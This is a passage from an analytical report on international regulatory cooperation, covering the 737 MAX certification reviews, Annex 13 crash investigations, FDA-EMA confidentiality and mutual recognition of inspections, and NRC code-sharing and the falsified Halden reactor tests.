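The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on it. That paper would probably have revealed that MCAS could move the tail far enough to overpower the pilots' main pitch control. The team made this judgement with hindsight, but people from ten regulators could have challenged it.

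The team made 12 main recommendations, though its members did not have to agree on all of them. It recommended that the FAA share technical safety information with other regulators "to the maximum extent possible". It also recommended that regulators work together to revise the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer leave the unchanged parts of an old design out of a new assessment. The team found that the FAA had followed this rule correctly, but that the rule took too little account of the ways that many small changes might interact.

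The FAA responded to the review in the preliminary summary of its own MAX investigation, published in August 2020. Some of the review's recommendations resemble measures Congress passed that December. The Changed Product Rule is harder to alter because regulators have harmonised their versions of it. Canadian officials told the parliamentary committee that a re-evaluation of the rule was under way and that the idea for it predated the accidents.

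### Europe's conditions for the MAX's return

EASA decided early on to review the aircraft itself rather than simply accept the FAA's verdict. *EU pledges in-depth review of Boeing Max before approving return* (Bloomberg News, 2019) reported that EASA would examine the whole flight-control system, including displays, alerts and the autopilot. In September 2019 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, gave the European Parliament four conditions for the aircraft's return. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, complete a broader review of the design, understand both accidents well enough and be satisfied that crews had adequate training. Ky also expected other countries to want a second opinion on future FAA approvals, according to AIN (2019).

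The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Canada followed on 20 January 2021 and EASA a week later. Two days before EASA's decision, European lawmakers were still pressing its executive director, Patrick Ky, about whether the agency had been independent enough of the FAA (Aviation Today, 2021).

The separate reviews led to differences. EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and temporarily barred autopilot use for certain high-precision landings. Turnbull said that Transport Canada had pushed hard for compulsory simulator training and that Boeing changed its position in early 2020. If he is right, this is one of the clearest cases in aviation of a foreign regulator changing a safety decision, the fifth level on the scale of results. But this is the regulator's own account, and Boeing was under pressure from many sources.

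### New law and new practice

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how that system might fail. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features. These provisions address what went wrong with MCAS. They help foreign regulators only indirectly, because the information goes to the FAA first.

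In August 2024 the FAA issued new rules on how manufacturers must analyse possible failures in aircraft systems. It cites them in its list of safety emphasis items for European airliners, and EASA (2025) added system safety to its own list for American airliners that December. Each agency has therefore marked for its own review the kind of analysis that failed in the MAX case.

The general procedures still favour less involvement. Under Revision 7, which the agencies amended in June 2025 according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page, they are to keep revising their lists of safety emphasis items with the aim of shortening them. There is no real contradiction if each item is removed because the two sides have agreed on how to handle it. But the agencies have an incentive to keep cutting, because hours saved are easy to report each year, while a hazard that somebody failed to notice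 doesn't appear in any statistic.

### Accident investigation under Annex 13

Countries have a much better record of sharing information after a crash. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them.

The country where an accident happens leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Each of them may send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and see all relevant evidence. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with more limited rights. The investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. If they need longer, they must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

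Annex 13 also protects evidence. An investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries must not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other uses, such as a prosecution, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. Without this kind of protection, pilots and engineers would have good reason to say nothing.

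The MAX investigations largely kept to the timetable. Indonesia and Ethiopia both produced preliminary reports within 30 days. Indonesia published its final report four days before the first anniversary of the Lion Air crash, and Ethiopia issued an interim report one day before the first anniversary of its own crash. Morgan reported in *Boeing Crash Could Be ‘Scandal To Rival Dieselgate’, Say MEPs* that Ethiopia also sent the flight recorder to France for analysis. But Ethiopia's final report took until December 2022, and American investigators complained that it did not properly include their comments. Compliance elsewhere is patchier, and airlines have long complained that many countries never publish a final report.

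The rules that protect an accident investigation also restrict who can learn from it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that the FAA, as a participant, could not reveal an investigation's progress or findings without the consent of the country leading it. Regulators outside the investigation had to trust the state of design to act in their interest. EASA was outside the investigation of the Ethiopian crash, according to *Safety of the Boeing 737 MAX* (Morano, 2019), a question from a member of the European Parliament to the European Commission. Canada's parliamentary committee wanted Annex 13 changed so that countries with relevant expertise or many victims could take a larger part in investigations.

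Even so, Annex 13 has an advantage over approval agreements because airliner crashes, unlike most faults at nuclear plants, are widely known. Other countries therefore know what information to ask for and can tell if they don't get it. A regulator validating a new design has no comparable event to show it what to ask for.

### Did recognition weaken scrutiny?

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who testified in Canada. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, accused Transport Canada of acting as a rubber stamp for the FAA. The head of the Air Canada Pilots Association said Canada should certify aircraft independently. Transport Canada rejected the charge and blamed Boeing for not telling the FAA the full extent of MCAS.

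The main argument for recognition is that regulators lack the staff to repeat each other's work. Certifying the Airbus A220 in Canada took about 160,000 hours, or roughly 90 years of work for one person. Even the FAA did not have enough experienced engineers to oversee Boeing properly, so smaller countries could hardly repeat its work on every American design. Recognition is also compatible with a very good safety record. Before the crashes, airliners worldwide averaged about one fatal accident in every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

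Supporters add that recognition frees staff to concentrate on the riskiest items. This is the weaker part of the case, because staff first have to know which items those are. Jodi Diamant, an engineer at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney Canada, told the Canadian committee that finding a hazard that neither the manufacturer nor the first regulator had flagged was like looking for "a needle in a haystack". With MCAS, both regulators chose what to examine based on the same misleading description. Extra staff would not have helped much without better information.

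But the Canadian test flight shows that a second review can be worthwhile without repeating the whole certification. A few pilots flew the aircraft and raised a question close to the central problem. The agreement with the United States did not prevent them from asking it, but Transport Canada approved the aircraft before getting an answer because airlines were waiting for deliveries.

Recognition therefore weakened scrutiny of the MAX, but abolishing it would be expensive and might not fix the problem. The Canadian committee proposed a cheaper remedy, withholding approval until the first regulator has resolved every significant concern. This would sometimes delay deliveries, but it would also give the manufacturer, which has the most complete information, a strong reason to address those concerns quickly.

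## Medicines regulators in the United States and Europe

Medicines regulators, like aviation regulators, depend heavily on what manufacturers tell them. American law also largely stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, from giving foreign regulators the manufacturing secrets it had learned from companies. The United States and Europe removed this barrier in stages between 2003 and 2019, and European inspectors can now read the FDA's factory reports in full.

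The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates many of the new medicines sold across the European Union, but national authorities inspect the factories. The FDA therefore needed arrangements with the EMA, the European Commission and eventually every member state.

### The 2003 arrangement

In September 2003 the FDA exchanged letters with EMA and the European Commission. In its letter, the FDA (2003) offered to share draft regulations, safety data on medicines already on sale, news of defects and recalls, the contents of companies' applications, and inspection reports. Both sides promised to protect confidential information and to consult each other if a third party asked for it. The arrangement created no legal duties and ran for a two-year trial period. EMA's *European Medicines Agency and U.S. Food and Drug Administration extend confidentiality arrangements* (2010) records that the agencies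 removed the end date that year.

The letter mentioned trade secrets, but American law hardly allowed the FDA to share them. The FDA's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), separate confidential commercial information from trade secrets about how a company makes its product. The FDA could send commercial information to a foreign regulator that promised in writing to protect it, if sharing it served public health. It needed the company's written permission to send trade secrets.

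The one exception was that a foreign scientist visiting the FDA to work on a joint review could see trade secrets there if the work required it. The FDA had to keep physical control of the documents, and the scientist had to sign a confidentiality promise and declare that they had no conflicting financial interest in the industry.

This rule most restricted the sharing of inspection reports, because explaining what is wrong with a factory usually requires describing how it works. NovaMedica (2016) reported that the FDA had been receiving unredacted European reports for years without being able to send its own unredacted reports in return. The FDA could ask each company for consent, but this was slow. *FDA May Seek Industry's Blanket Consent For Trade Secret Info Release*, in The Tan Sheet, reported that an FDA official told a public meeting that the agency was looking for an alternative to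 asking case by case.

During this period the Europeans gave more complete reports than they received, which does not fit very well with Hathaway's argument that each side shares because it wants to keep receiving information. The Europeans may have valued the rest of the exchange enough to accept the imbalance, or hoped sharing would lead to mutual recognition.

The rest of the exchange was fairly well organised. Under the FDA, European Commission and EMA's *Implementation Plan for Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2004), the agencies swapped three lists every quarter, starting that October. One covered applications they were reviewing or had just decided, another covered recent and planned inspections at selected factories, and the last covered guidelines in preparation. A regulator could read the lists and then ask for details. Transport Canada had no similar system for the 737 MAX, and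 did not know it was missing the FAA's full analysis.

The agencies started small, asking staff during 2004 and 2005 to limit other non-emergency exchanges to a few subjects, including side effects, difficult applications and advance notice of serious penalties against manufacturers. They also planned to compare their reviews of at least two medicines, one they had agreed on and one they had not. After a year they would audit the whole exchange to see whether it was timely, relevant and worth the effort.

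### The trade-secret law of 2012

The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which became law in July 2012, let the FDA send trade secrets to foreign governments without asking the company. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, has strict conditions:

- The head of the FDA must certify that the foreign government has both the legal authority and a demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets. Nobody else at the agency can do this.
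- The foreign government must promise in writing to keep the information secret unless the company agrees to its release or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.
- The FDA can share trade secrets from a factory inspection only with a government that has the power to obtain them itself and that will use them only for civil regulation.
- The FDA can share other trade secrets only for an investigation, or to prompt one, and only if it has reasonable grounds to think that a drug could well cause death or serious harm.

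The law covers factory inspections and dangerous drugs, but not the routine review of new medicines. If European reviewers want to see the manufacturing secrets in an ordinary application to the FDA, the company still has to give permission.

The condition on inspections made the change easier for industry to accept, because a company loses little when its secrets go to a regulator that could have demanded them anyway. A body that sees AI developers' secrets only with their consent could not meet this condition.

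Congress has also allowed the FDA to refuse freedom-of-information requests for certain drug information that a foreign government supplied in confidence under a written agreement. This protection lasts 36 months unless the agreement specifies a different period. The FDA cannot use it to withhold information from Congress or defy a court order.

### The European commitment of 2017

The FDA first used the new power with Europe five years later. EMA and the Commission's health department signed a new confidentiality commitment in 2017, after the head of the FDA had certified them. The text, which the FDA publishes, lets the FDA send them trade secrets at their request but does not oblige it to send anything. Like the 2003 letters, it creates no rights or obligations under international law.

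The Europeans could not promise complete secrecy, because EU law gives the public a right of access to official documents. They promised to use the exceptions in that law "in good faith" to refuse requests. They also promised to tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament tried to obtain information it had shared, unless doing so would harm the inquiry. A European court could still order a release. The FDA's main protection is that it can stop sharing, and the commitment warns that public disclosure "could seriously jeopardize" further cooperation.

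The commitment also let EMA and the Commission pass trade secrets only to national authorities that had their own arrangement with the FDA. This is an example of originator control, the rule that whoever supplied information decides who else may see it. The restriction was important because the inspectors worked for the national authorities. Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, first reported that the agencies would soon share trade secrets. He then had to add a clarification from the FDA that it must sign an agreement with each EU country before sending unredacted inspection reports there.

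### How each side assessed the other's inspectors

The United States and the European Community signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, with an annex on inspections of medicine factories. They never fully implemented the annex, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Redacted reports probably made this harder, since an inspector can hardly rely on a colleague's findings with the details blacked out. In 2017 the two sides amended the annex and tried again.

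Each side checked that the other's inspectors could enforce good manufacturing practice, the rules meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine is clean and correctly made. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) describes the American assessment, which began in 2014. European officials were auditing each of the EU's 28 national inspectorates, and FDA experts observed the audits. The FDA also checked each country's safeguards against conflicts of interest and signed a confidentiality commitment with each regulator. The EU assessed the FDA in turn and confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own.

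Mutual recognition of inspections of medicine manufacturers began on 1 November 2017 with a first group of countries that included France, Italy and Spain. Ireland followed in June 2018 and Germany in June 2019. Slovakia was the last to join, on 11 July 2019, when the Belgian regulator FAGG-AFMPS announced in *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections* that the agreement was fully in force for certain human medicines.

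Slaughter and Raustiala would expect informal exchange to build trust and make a firmer agreement possible later. The medicines case supports them, although the formal agreement came first and failed. It worked only after 14 years of informal exchange, a change in American law and an assessment of every inspectorate. Trust between officials would not have been enough without the change in the law, because the FDA's staff could not waive the trade-secret rule.

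The agreement excludes human blood and tissues, and does not yet cover human vaccines, medicines made from plasma or medicines still in trials. Each side has also kept safeguards in case it loses confidence in the other. Either side may inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time. *Despite MRA*, an article for manufacturers, points out that a regulator may decline to accept the other's inspection document in specific circumstances.

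### Inspections avoided and redirected

Before 2017, American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even when it had a strong safety record. The FDA says this has since become the exception. By December 2019, it had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, according to Abdoo. European authorities had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 for them. *MRA* quotes an FDA report that relying on partners cut routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019.

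In July 2019, Europe also stopped requiring importers to retest human medicines that the manufacturer had already made and tested in the United States. Both changes reach the fourth level on the scale of results, because one side stopped repeating work that the other had already done.

More recent figures are difficult to interpret. GMP Publishing's *FDA*, a summary of the agency's quality report for fiscal 2024, gives a record 198 partner inspections. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025 gives only 61, plus 1,248 by the FDA itself. But the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for the same year lists 392 routine inspections by foreign regulators that the agency recognised, 368 of them under the European Union.

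The annual report covers animal medicines and more kinds of biological product, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The two reports may count different steps, such as receiving a partner's report and using it to assess a factory. Until the FDA explains the figures, the drop from 198 to 61 is poor evidence that cooperation has declined. By another count in the quality report, the FDA used 69 partner inspections to help decide pending applications, more than in any earlier year.

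The agreement was also meant to free inspectors for riskier factories elsewhere, but the evidence that it did so is much weaker. The FDA reports how many factories it inspects abroad, but not which of those inspections were possible only because it skipped one in Europe. It is also unclear which factories are riskier. In fiscal 2025, about 8% of inspections in China led to the most serious classification, compared with 18% worldwide and almost 22% in the United States. Chinese factories may not be better, however, since a factory that knows an inspector is coming can prepare.

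The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine studied recognition agreements around the world at the FDA's request. Abdoo reports that their committee found "a surprising lack of data" on how well these agreements worked, and wanted regulators to measure benefits to public health as well as inspections. The FDA agreed that it needed more data. Its latest quality report counts thousands of defects in medicines but does not connect them with mutual recognition, so it is unknown whether the agreement has prevented harm to patients.

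The two sides have continued to extend the agreement. Recognition for veterinary medicines began in May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the relevant European authorities in May 2026. Since October 2025, EU authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States. They decide case by case whether to do so, and may use an FDA report to postpone an inspection they would normally carry out before approving a medicine. The FDA has also begun using its partners' inspections in other countries. Sharing these inspections could save more work than the original agreement, because both sides buy medicines from many of the same factories in Asia.

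### Clusters, parallel advice and Project Orbis

Inspections establish whether a company can make a medicine properly. The agencies also cooperate on the harder question of whether the medicine works and is safe enough to sell, but each decides that question for itself.

Much of this cooperation takes place in clusters, which are standing groups of specialists from both agencies on subjects such as children's medicines, cancer, rare diseases, vaccines and biostatistics. EMA stresses that the clusters are not for making joint decisions. They are useful because a reviewer who sees a problem in an application can check whether a colleague abroad shares the concern. Regulators who discussed their work in the Pink Sheet's *Drug Review Pathways & Approval Standards* said that cluster calls helped to validate their concerns.

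Parallel scientific advice happens while a company is still planning its research. The company puts its questions to both agencies together, ideally so that it can design one trial that satisfies both. The agencies included a pilot in their 2004 plan. In principle this could save more than any other form of cooperation, because repeating a large trial is expensive and exposes more patients to an experimental drug. But Citeline's *Parallel Advice* reported that few manufacturers were using the programme and that the FDA was considering ending it. Companies may have worried that they would have to meet the stricter agency's demands on every point. EMA still listed parallel advice among its joint work with the FDA when it announced the results of the Kashoki study.

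The FDA started Project Orbis in 2019 for cancer drugs. A company applies to several regulators at about the same time, and their reviewers discuss the application while they work on it. Each country then makes its own decision. Britain, Switzerland, Canada and Australia are among the partners, but the EMA is not. The main benefit for smaller countries is that they receive applications sooner. Companies otherwise often apply to them long after applying to the FDA, so patients wait even if the local review is quick.

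A regulator that agrees with the FDA does not necessarily review a drug faster. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined how other regulators handled cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through its faster routes. Of the 18 Australian approvals it could assess, five matched the FDA's completely. Those five had a median review time of 394 days, compared with 382 for the others, but the sample is too small for that difference to mean much. Of 28 European approvals, 19 relied on the same main trials as the FDA's but differed in at least one part of the analysis.

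*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* covers 2013 to 2023 and finds that, for drugs approved by both, EMA's approval came about five weeks later on average. This average is crude because it was calculated from calendar years instead of exact dates. Some gaps were much larger. For example, EMA approved one drug 11 years before the FDA and another nine years after.

### How often the two agencies agree

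Kashoki and colleagues (2020), a team of officials from both agencies, compared the decisions that the two agencies made between 2014 and 2016 on 107 applications for new medicines. They checked whether each agency approved the medicine, what type of approval it gave and which patients the approval covered. Most of their information came from the reviews that each agency publishes to explain its decisions.

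The agencies agreed on 91% of applications at first and on 98% after companies had resubmitted or asked for a re-examination, according to Paquet. In most of the early disagreements, EMA approved a medicine that the FDA had turned down. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that only two disagreements remained. EMA, but not the FDA, had approved the fertility drug corifollitropin alfa and the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren.

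When the agencies differed over approval, the type of approval or the patients covered, it was most often because they reached different conclusions about whether the medicine worked. The second most common reason was that they had seen different clinical data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so EMA sometimes received extra trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. This was especially common for cancer drugs. The FDA gave 12 of 25 cancer drugs accelerated approval, which it can grant on earlier evidence, while EMA used its comparable routes for seven.

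The agencies can disagree about the same evidence. In 2017 the FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease, citing a trial in which patients who took it had fewer hospital visits for painful crises. Two years later the EMA's expert committee concluded that the main study had not shown this benefit.

EMA's announcement of the results includes two explanations for why the agencies usually agree. Zaide Frias, the head of EMA's human medicines division, called the high rate of agreement "the result of expanded investment in dialogue and cooperation since 2003". Further down, the announcement includes a more cautious claim, which is much easier to defend, that the joint groups "may be contributing" to the agreement.

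Two agencies can agree very often by chance, because companies usually apply only after their trials have gone well and regulators therefore approve most applications. If each agency approved 95% of applications and refused the other 5% at random, they would both approve 90.25% and both refuse 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. The real agencies do not decide at random, but 91% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The same problem affects a later comparison by the FDA, which found 95% agreement on generic drugs between 2017 and 2020. That comparison also did not check whether companies had sent both agencies the same data.

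Requests for special support during development are a harder test, because the agencies refuse many more of them. *Considering Global Development* covers 176 products whose developers had applied to the FDA for breakthrough status, or its equivalent for regenerative medicines, and to EMA for its PRIME scheme. The agencies agreed on 63.6% of them, which is more than chance would predict, but not by a huge margin. If each agency had granted the same share of requests at random, they would have agreed on between 43% and 50%, depending on how many of the 64 requests on which they disagreed each had granted.

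The schemes' different rules explain some of the gap. However, companies had given the agencies different data in only seven of the 58 disagreements that the study examined closely. Even after years of cluster meetings, the two agencies still interpreted the same evidence differently.

Companies may have done more than the agencies to produce the final 98%. Brennan quotes the finding that most medicines the FDA approved on a second attempt were approved after the company sent it the extra data EMA had seen during its first review. If so, the FDA changed its decision because companies sent it better evidence, and it might have done so without any contact with EMA.

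A better argument for cooperation is that the agencies raised very similar scientific questions about the same applications, as Kashoki and colleagues found. Cluster discussions could have caused this, but so could the guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on how to test medicines. Those guidelines are also a product of international cooperation, so cooperation may have made the agencies' decisions more alike mainly by settling test methods in advance, and less by letting reviewers discuss particular drugs.

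To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare agreement before and after 2003, or compare applications that the clusters discussed with similar ones that they did not. The Kashoki study did neither, and EMA described it as the agencies' first comparison of this kind, so no earlier figure was available. Comparing discussed and undiscussed applications would also be hard because clusters probably spend most of their time on difficult cases, which could make them look useless, or even harmful, when they were doing a lot of good.

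### The FDA since 2025

Recognition depends on both regulators staying competent, and the FDA was short of inspectors even before the Trump administration cut its staff. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections of drug manufacturers in fiscal 2023, 36% fewer than in fiscal 2019. It recommended that the agency do more to keep its inspectors.

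In 2025 the FDA lost a significant part of its budget and workforce. Pharma Manufacturing (2025) reported that the agency nevertheless stepped up enforcement, including unannounced inspections of foreign factories, particularly in China and India. By the agency's own count, drug inspections rose from 972 in fiscal 2024 to 1,248 in fiscal 2025. Almost all of the increase was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546.

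Even the domestic increase may be smaller than it looks. The 2025 quality report was the first to include makers of medical gases such as oxygen, which have 1,698 sites in the United States. If the FDA counted inspections of these sites in 2025 but not in 2024, part of the increase comes from the change in coverage.

Cooperation on inspections has grown despite the cuts. In 2025 and 2026, the use of partner inspections for pending applications reached a record, Europe decided to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, and the veterinary assessments were completed. A regulator with fewer staff has good reason to use its partners' work. Joint scientific work may be more vulnerable, because cluster meetings take reviewers' time and no law requires them to attend.

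The cuts also create a risk for Europe. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA had the "capability, capacity and procedures" to inspect to European standards, but an agency can lose capacity without changing its procedures. The 2017 confidentiality commitment requires the Europeans to tell the FDA about changes in law or policy that affect their ability to keep secrets. European regulators need a similar warning if the FDA no longer has enough experienced inspectors, especially now that they can use FDA reports to postpone their own inspections of factories in other countries.

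## Jointly funded nuclear safety research

Medicines regulators mostly exchange information that one of them already has. Nuclear regulators do that too, but also share the cost of research that few could do alone. Engineers need a test reactor to find out how reactor fuel fails, and they spend decades writing and checking the software used to predict an accident.

### Simulation codes in return for money and checks

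The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs two programmes that give foreign partners its simulation software, known as codes, in return for money and technical work. The Code Applications and Maintenance Program (CAMP) covers the movement of water and heat through a reactor, for instance after a cooling pipe breaks. It has members in more than 20 countries, according to its Slovenian coordinator, the Jožef Stefan Institute (2019). The Cooperative Severe Accident Research Program (CSARP) covers accidents bad enough to melt the fuel. It began in 1988 and by 2015 had more than 25 member countries, according to the NRC's *Cooperative Severe Accident Research Program (CSARP)* (2015). Its best-known code, MELCOR, has users in around 30 countries, and the NRC has used it to analyse the Fukushima accident.

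The NRC's *Implementing Agreement Relating to Participation in the Thermal-Hydraulic Code Applications and Maintenance*, a five-year agreement from 2017, required the Czech nuclear regulator to pay $10,000 a year for CAMP and to report once a year on how well the codes performed. For CSARP, the NRC's *Implementing Agreement Between the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) required the regulator to pay $25,000 a year and share the results of its own research on severe accidents. Both texts state that they are not international agreements and create no international legal rights.

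The cash contributions are token amounts. If 25 countries each paid the Czech rate for CAMP, the NRC would collect $250,000 a year, enough to pay only a few engineers.

The reports in which members assess the codes are the more valuable contribution. To assess a code, a member uses it to simulate an experiment or an event at a real plant, then compares the calculation with the measurements. A mismatch may reveal a programming error or a poor model of the physics. Members meet up to twice a year to report and rank the errors, and the NRC corrects as many as its budget allows. CAMP and its predecessor have produced more than 200 published reports, according to the NRC's *The Code Application and Maintenance Program (CAMP)*. Taiwan's power company and atomic energy agency, which joined in 2004, contributed one of them (NRC, 2024).

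Partners also improve the codes. Under CSARP, the Czech regulator must send back every change it makes to them. Its planned contributions included better physical models for MELCOR and tools for preparing the code's input. In CAMP, the NRC incorporates users' improvements into RELAP5, an older code still popular abroad.

The NRC needs these corrections because it uses the CAMP codes to check American plant operators' calculations and to support its certification of new reactor designs. A correction from Prague or Taipei can therefore affect an American licensing decision, although it would be very hard to trace a particular decision back to one.

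The codes come with strict limits on sharing and use. The Czech regulator may give them to contractors in the Czech Republic that need them and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Nobody may use them to design a new reactor. Foreign firms may not use them to support refuelling or higher power output at American plants unless an American subsidiary does the analysis. An NRC form also forbids individual users from taking a copy away from their workplace.

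The NRC considered the drawbacks of these limits in a paper on foreign commercial use (NRC, 1999). Lifting the restrictions would help keep foreign members in the programmes, and more members would mean more checks on the codes. But the NRC would appear to be subsidising foreign companies. The Czech agreements still forbid commercial use without the NRC's consent, so the worry about subsidies seems largely to have outweighed these benefits.

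A shared code can also spread errors. One of CAMP's aims is to maintain "a single, internationally recognized code version", which makes results easy to compare. But if two regulators run the same code on the same plant, they can both get the same wrong answer. The main protection is to test the code against experiments, and few laboratories can perform the most important ones.

### The Halden reactor

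The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), organises joint projects in which members from several countries pay for safety experiments and share the results. The Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which began in 1958, was among the longest-lived. It used a small reactor belonging to Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and researchers could take measurements inside the fuel rods while the reactor was running. According to the NEA, about 80 regulators, research bodies and companies in 17 countries supported the project's fuel and materials research.

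IFE used the reactor for a joint programme, which members funded, normally for three years at a time. All members could see the results. IFE also sold reactor tests to individual companies, and only the customer received those results.

Some members of the joint programme contributed materials. For one test, the French companies EDF and Framatome supplied used fuel from the Gravelines power station, according to the IAEA's *Halden Reactor Test IFA-650.10 (PWR)*. Outsiders could later get some of the Halden data, which the NEA makes available on request to organisations in its member countries.

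The joint tests addressed questions that regulators face when they license fuel. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel heat up, swell and may burst. Regulators set safety limits for this kind of accident, but the early experiments had mostly used fresh fuel, while power companies were getting more and more energy from each rod before replacing it. The NEA's *Safety Significance of the Halden IFA-650 LOCA Test Results* (2010) discusses a Halden test on very heavily used fuel, which had produced 92 megawatt-days of energy per kilogram. When the tube burst, the fuel broke into fragments and some of it escaped. Only a little fuel moved in the test of the French fuel, which had produced 61 megawatt-days per kilogram. Two tests are too few to show how much heavy use matters, but they gave regulators good reason to check whether their limits still held.

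Halden data were also used to validate the computer codes that predict how fuel behaves, according to the NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*. Agencies that used these codes could therefore depend on Halden measurements even if they had never sent anyone to Norway.

IFE's board closed the reactor permanently in June 2018 for technical and financial reasons. A review for Norges forskningsråd, the Norwegian research council, had described the financial problem several years earlier. IFE's wage bill rose with Norwegian pay, but its fixed income from the joint project did not keep up. Japanese customers had also ordered less work since the Fukushima accident. Many countries regarded the reactor as a strategic asset, as NEA (2019) put it, but together they did not pay enough to keep it open.

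### The falsified tests

In spring 2019 IFE interviewed staff about the closure and its plan to move old results into a new database. Some staff alleged that colleagues had tampered with past experiments. IFE hired outside investigators, who examined eight projects for seven customers in Japan, Canada, the United States and France. They found misconduct in five projects for four customers. The most complete public account is *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024), the final report of the Norwegian nuclear regulator, DSA.

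All five projects were commercial contracts. It would therefore be wrong to say that IFE is known to have falsified the joint project's data.

One method of cheating was to alter the measurements. Instruments in the reactor produced electrical signals, which IFE's software converted into temperatures and pressures. In some projects, somebody had added a step, hidden from ordinary users of the software, that adjusted the signals before conversion so that the results met the customer's specification. The control room used a separate program that gave the true values, so comparing the two might have exposed the cheating.

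The other method was to change the experiment without telling the customer. An official at the Norwegian regulator sent the NRC details of a test for an American customer that was meant to imitate a cracked fuel rod (Sneve 2020). Water was supposed to enter the rod through a valve no more than 50 millimetres away. In the first attempt, the valves failed within weeks. For the second, IFE used ordinary valves about 16 metres away, outside the reactor, so the test no longer resembled a real fuel failure. IFE allegedly kept two sets of drawings, one for the customer and one showing what it had actually built.

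DSA concluded that the motive for the misconduct was financial. IFE was short of funds in the early 1990s and depended on a few large customers, who could refuse to pay or take their business elsewhere if a test missed its specification. Some of IFE's managers at the time took part in the misconduct or knew about it. IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* dates the misconduct from 1995 to 2003, but DSA found that IFE ran a Canadian company's test with the water flowing in the wrong direction until 2016.

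The evidence that the joint project's data were not falsified is reasonable but incomplete. The investigators asked staff about it, searched emails and checked a sample of joint experiments that resembled the falsified ones. They found nothing wrong, and attributed this to all the member countries being able to see the results. That explanation is not very convincing by itself, because people who see only converted data cannot detect a change made before conversion. Different incentives seem more likely to have protected the joint project. Its members had agreed to fund a programme of research, so IFE had less to lose by admitting that one test had gone badly.

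### What regulators did about it

In July 2019 DSA ordered IFE to explain the matter, and in September it opened a formal inspection. By May 2020, when IFE made the case public, DSA had informed the nuclear regulators of the countries where companies might have used the results. An NRC official asked for the technical reports so that he could find the right experts to help, and in June DSA sent a summary and details of the American test.

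The regulators then had to depend on the companies, because only a customer knew whether it had used the false results in a fuel design or a safety calculation. Three of the four told IFE that there had been no effect on safety, because they had not used the results or the results had mattered little. The fourth had not answered when DSA closed its inspection in October 2024, more than five years after the allegations. DSA's report does not mention any foreign regulator that withdrew an approval or ordered new tests.

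This is weak reassurance, since each company was judging its own products. DSA warned that the consequences could have been serious if customers had relied more heavily on the results and had not checked them against other studies. It told IFE not to use the affected results in later research or share them with anyone else. Norway's economic crime authority declined to investigate, mainly because most of the alleged offences were probably too old to prosecute, according to IFE's *Økokrim dismisses formal complaint*.

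Confidentiality made it harder for anyone else to check. Customers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before the investigators would give them the details, and at first neither IFE nor DSA would name the customers in public. The environmental group Bellona (2020) demanded to know which countries had received false data. Journalists uncovered much of the information. The broadcaster NRK named a Canadian state company, and *Haldenreaktorens hemmelige kunde i USA* (2022), in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, describes how the magazine discovered that IFE had contacted Hitachi and Mitsubishi. DSA's 2024 report named two of the four affected customers, the Canadian company AECL and Mitsubishi.

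The NRC at first refused to give the magazine the American customer's name, saying it was confidential commercial information. It released the name on appeal, after the company said it had no objection, according to a letter from the NRC's chief information officer (Nelson, 2021). At that stage DSA was letting each foreign regulator decide whether to publish. In the meantime, a regulator in a country with no affected customer could know about the misconduct but not whether a company selling fuel or parts to its own plants had received false data.

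The cheating in Halden's commercial tests went unnoticed for about twenty years, until IFE's own staff reported it. No customer discovered it by repeating the work, which would have required another test reactor and a lot of money. Comparing results with other studies helps only if other studies exist. A cheaper safeguard would be to send the raw signals to someone outside the laboratory to convert independently. That would have exposed the altered temperatures, but probably not the misplaced valve, which an outsider would have had to inspect in person.

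### The projects that replaced Halden

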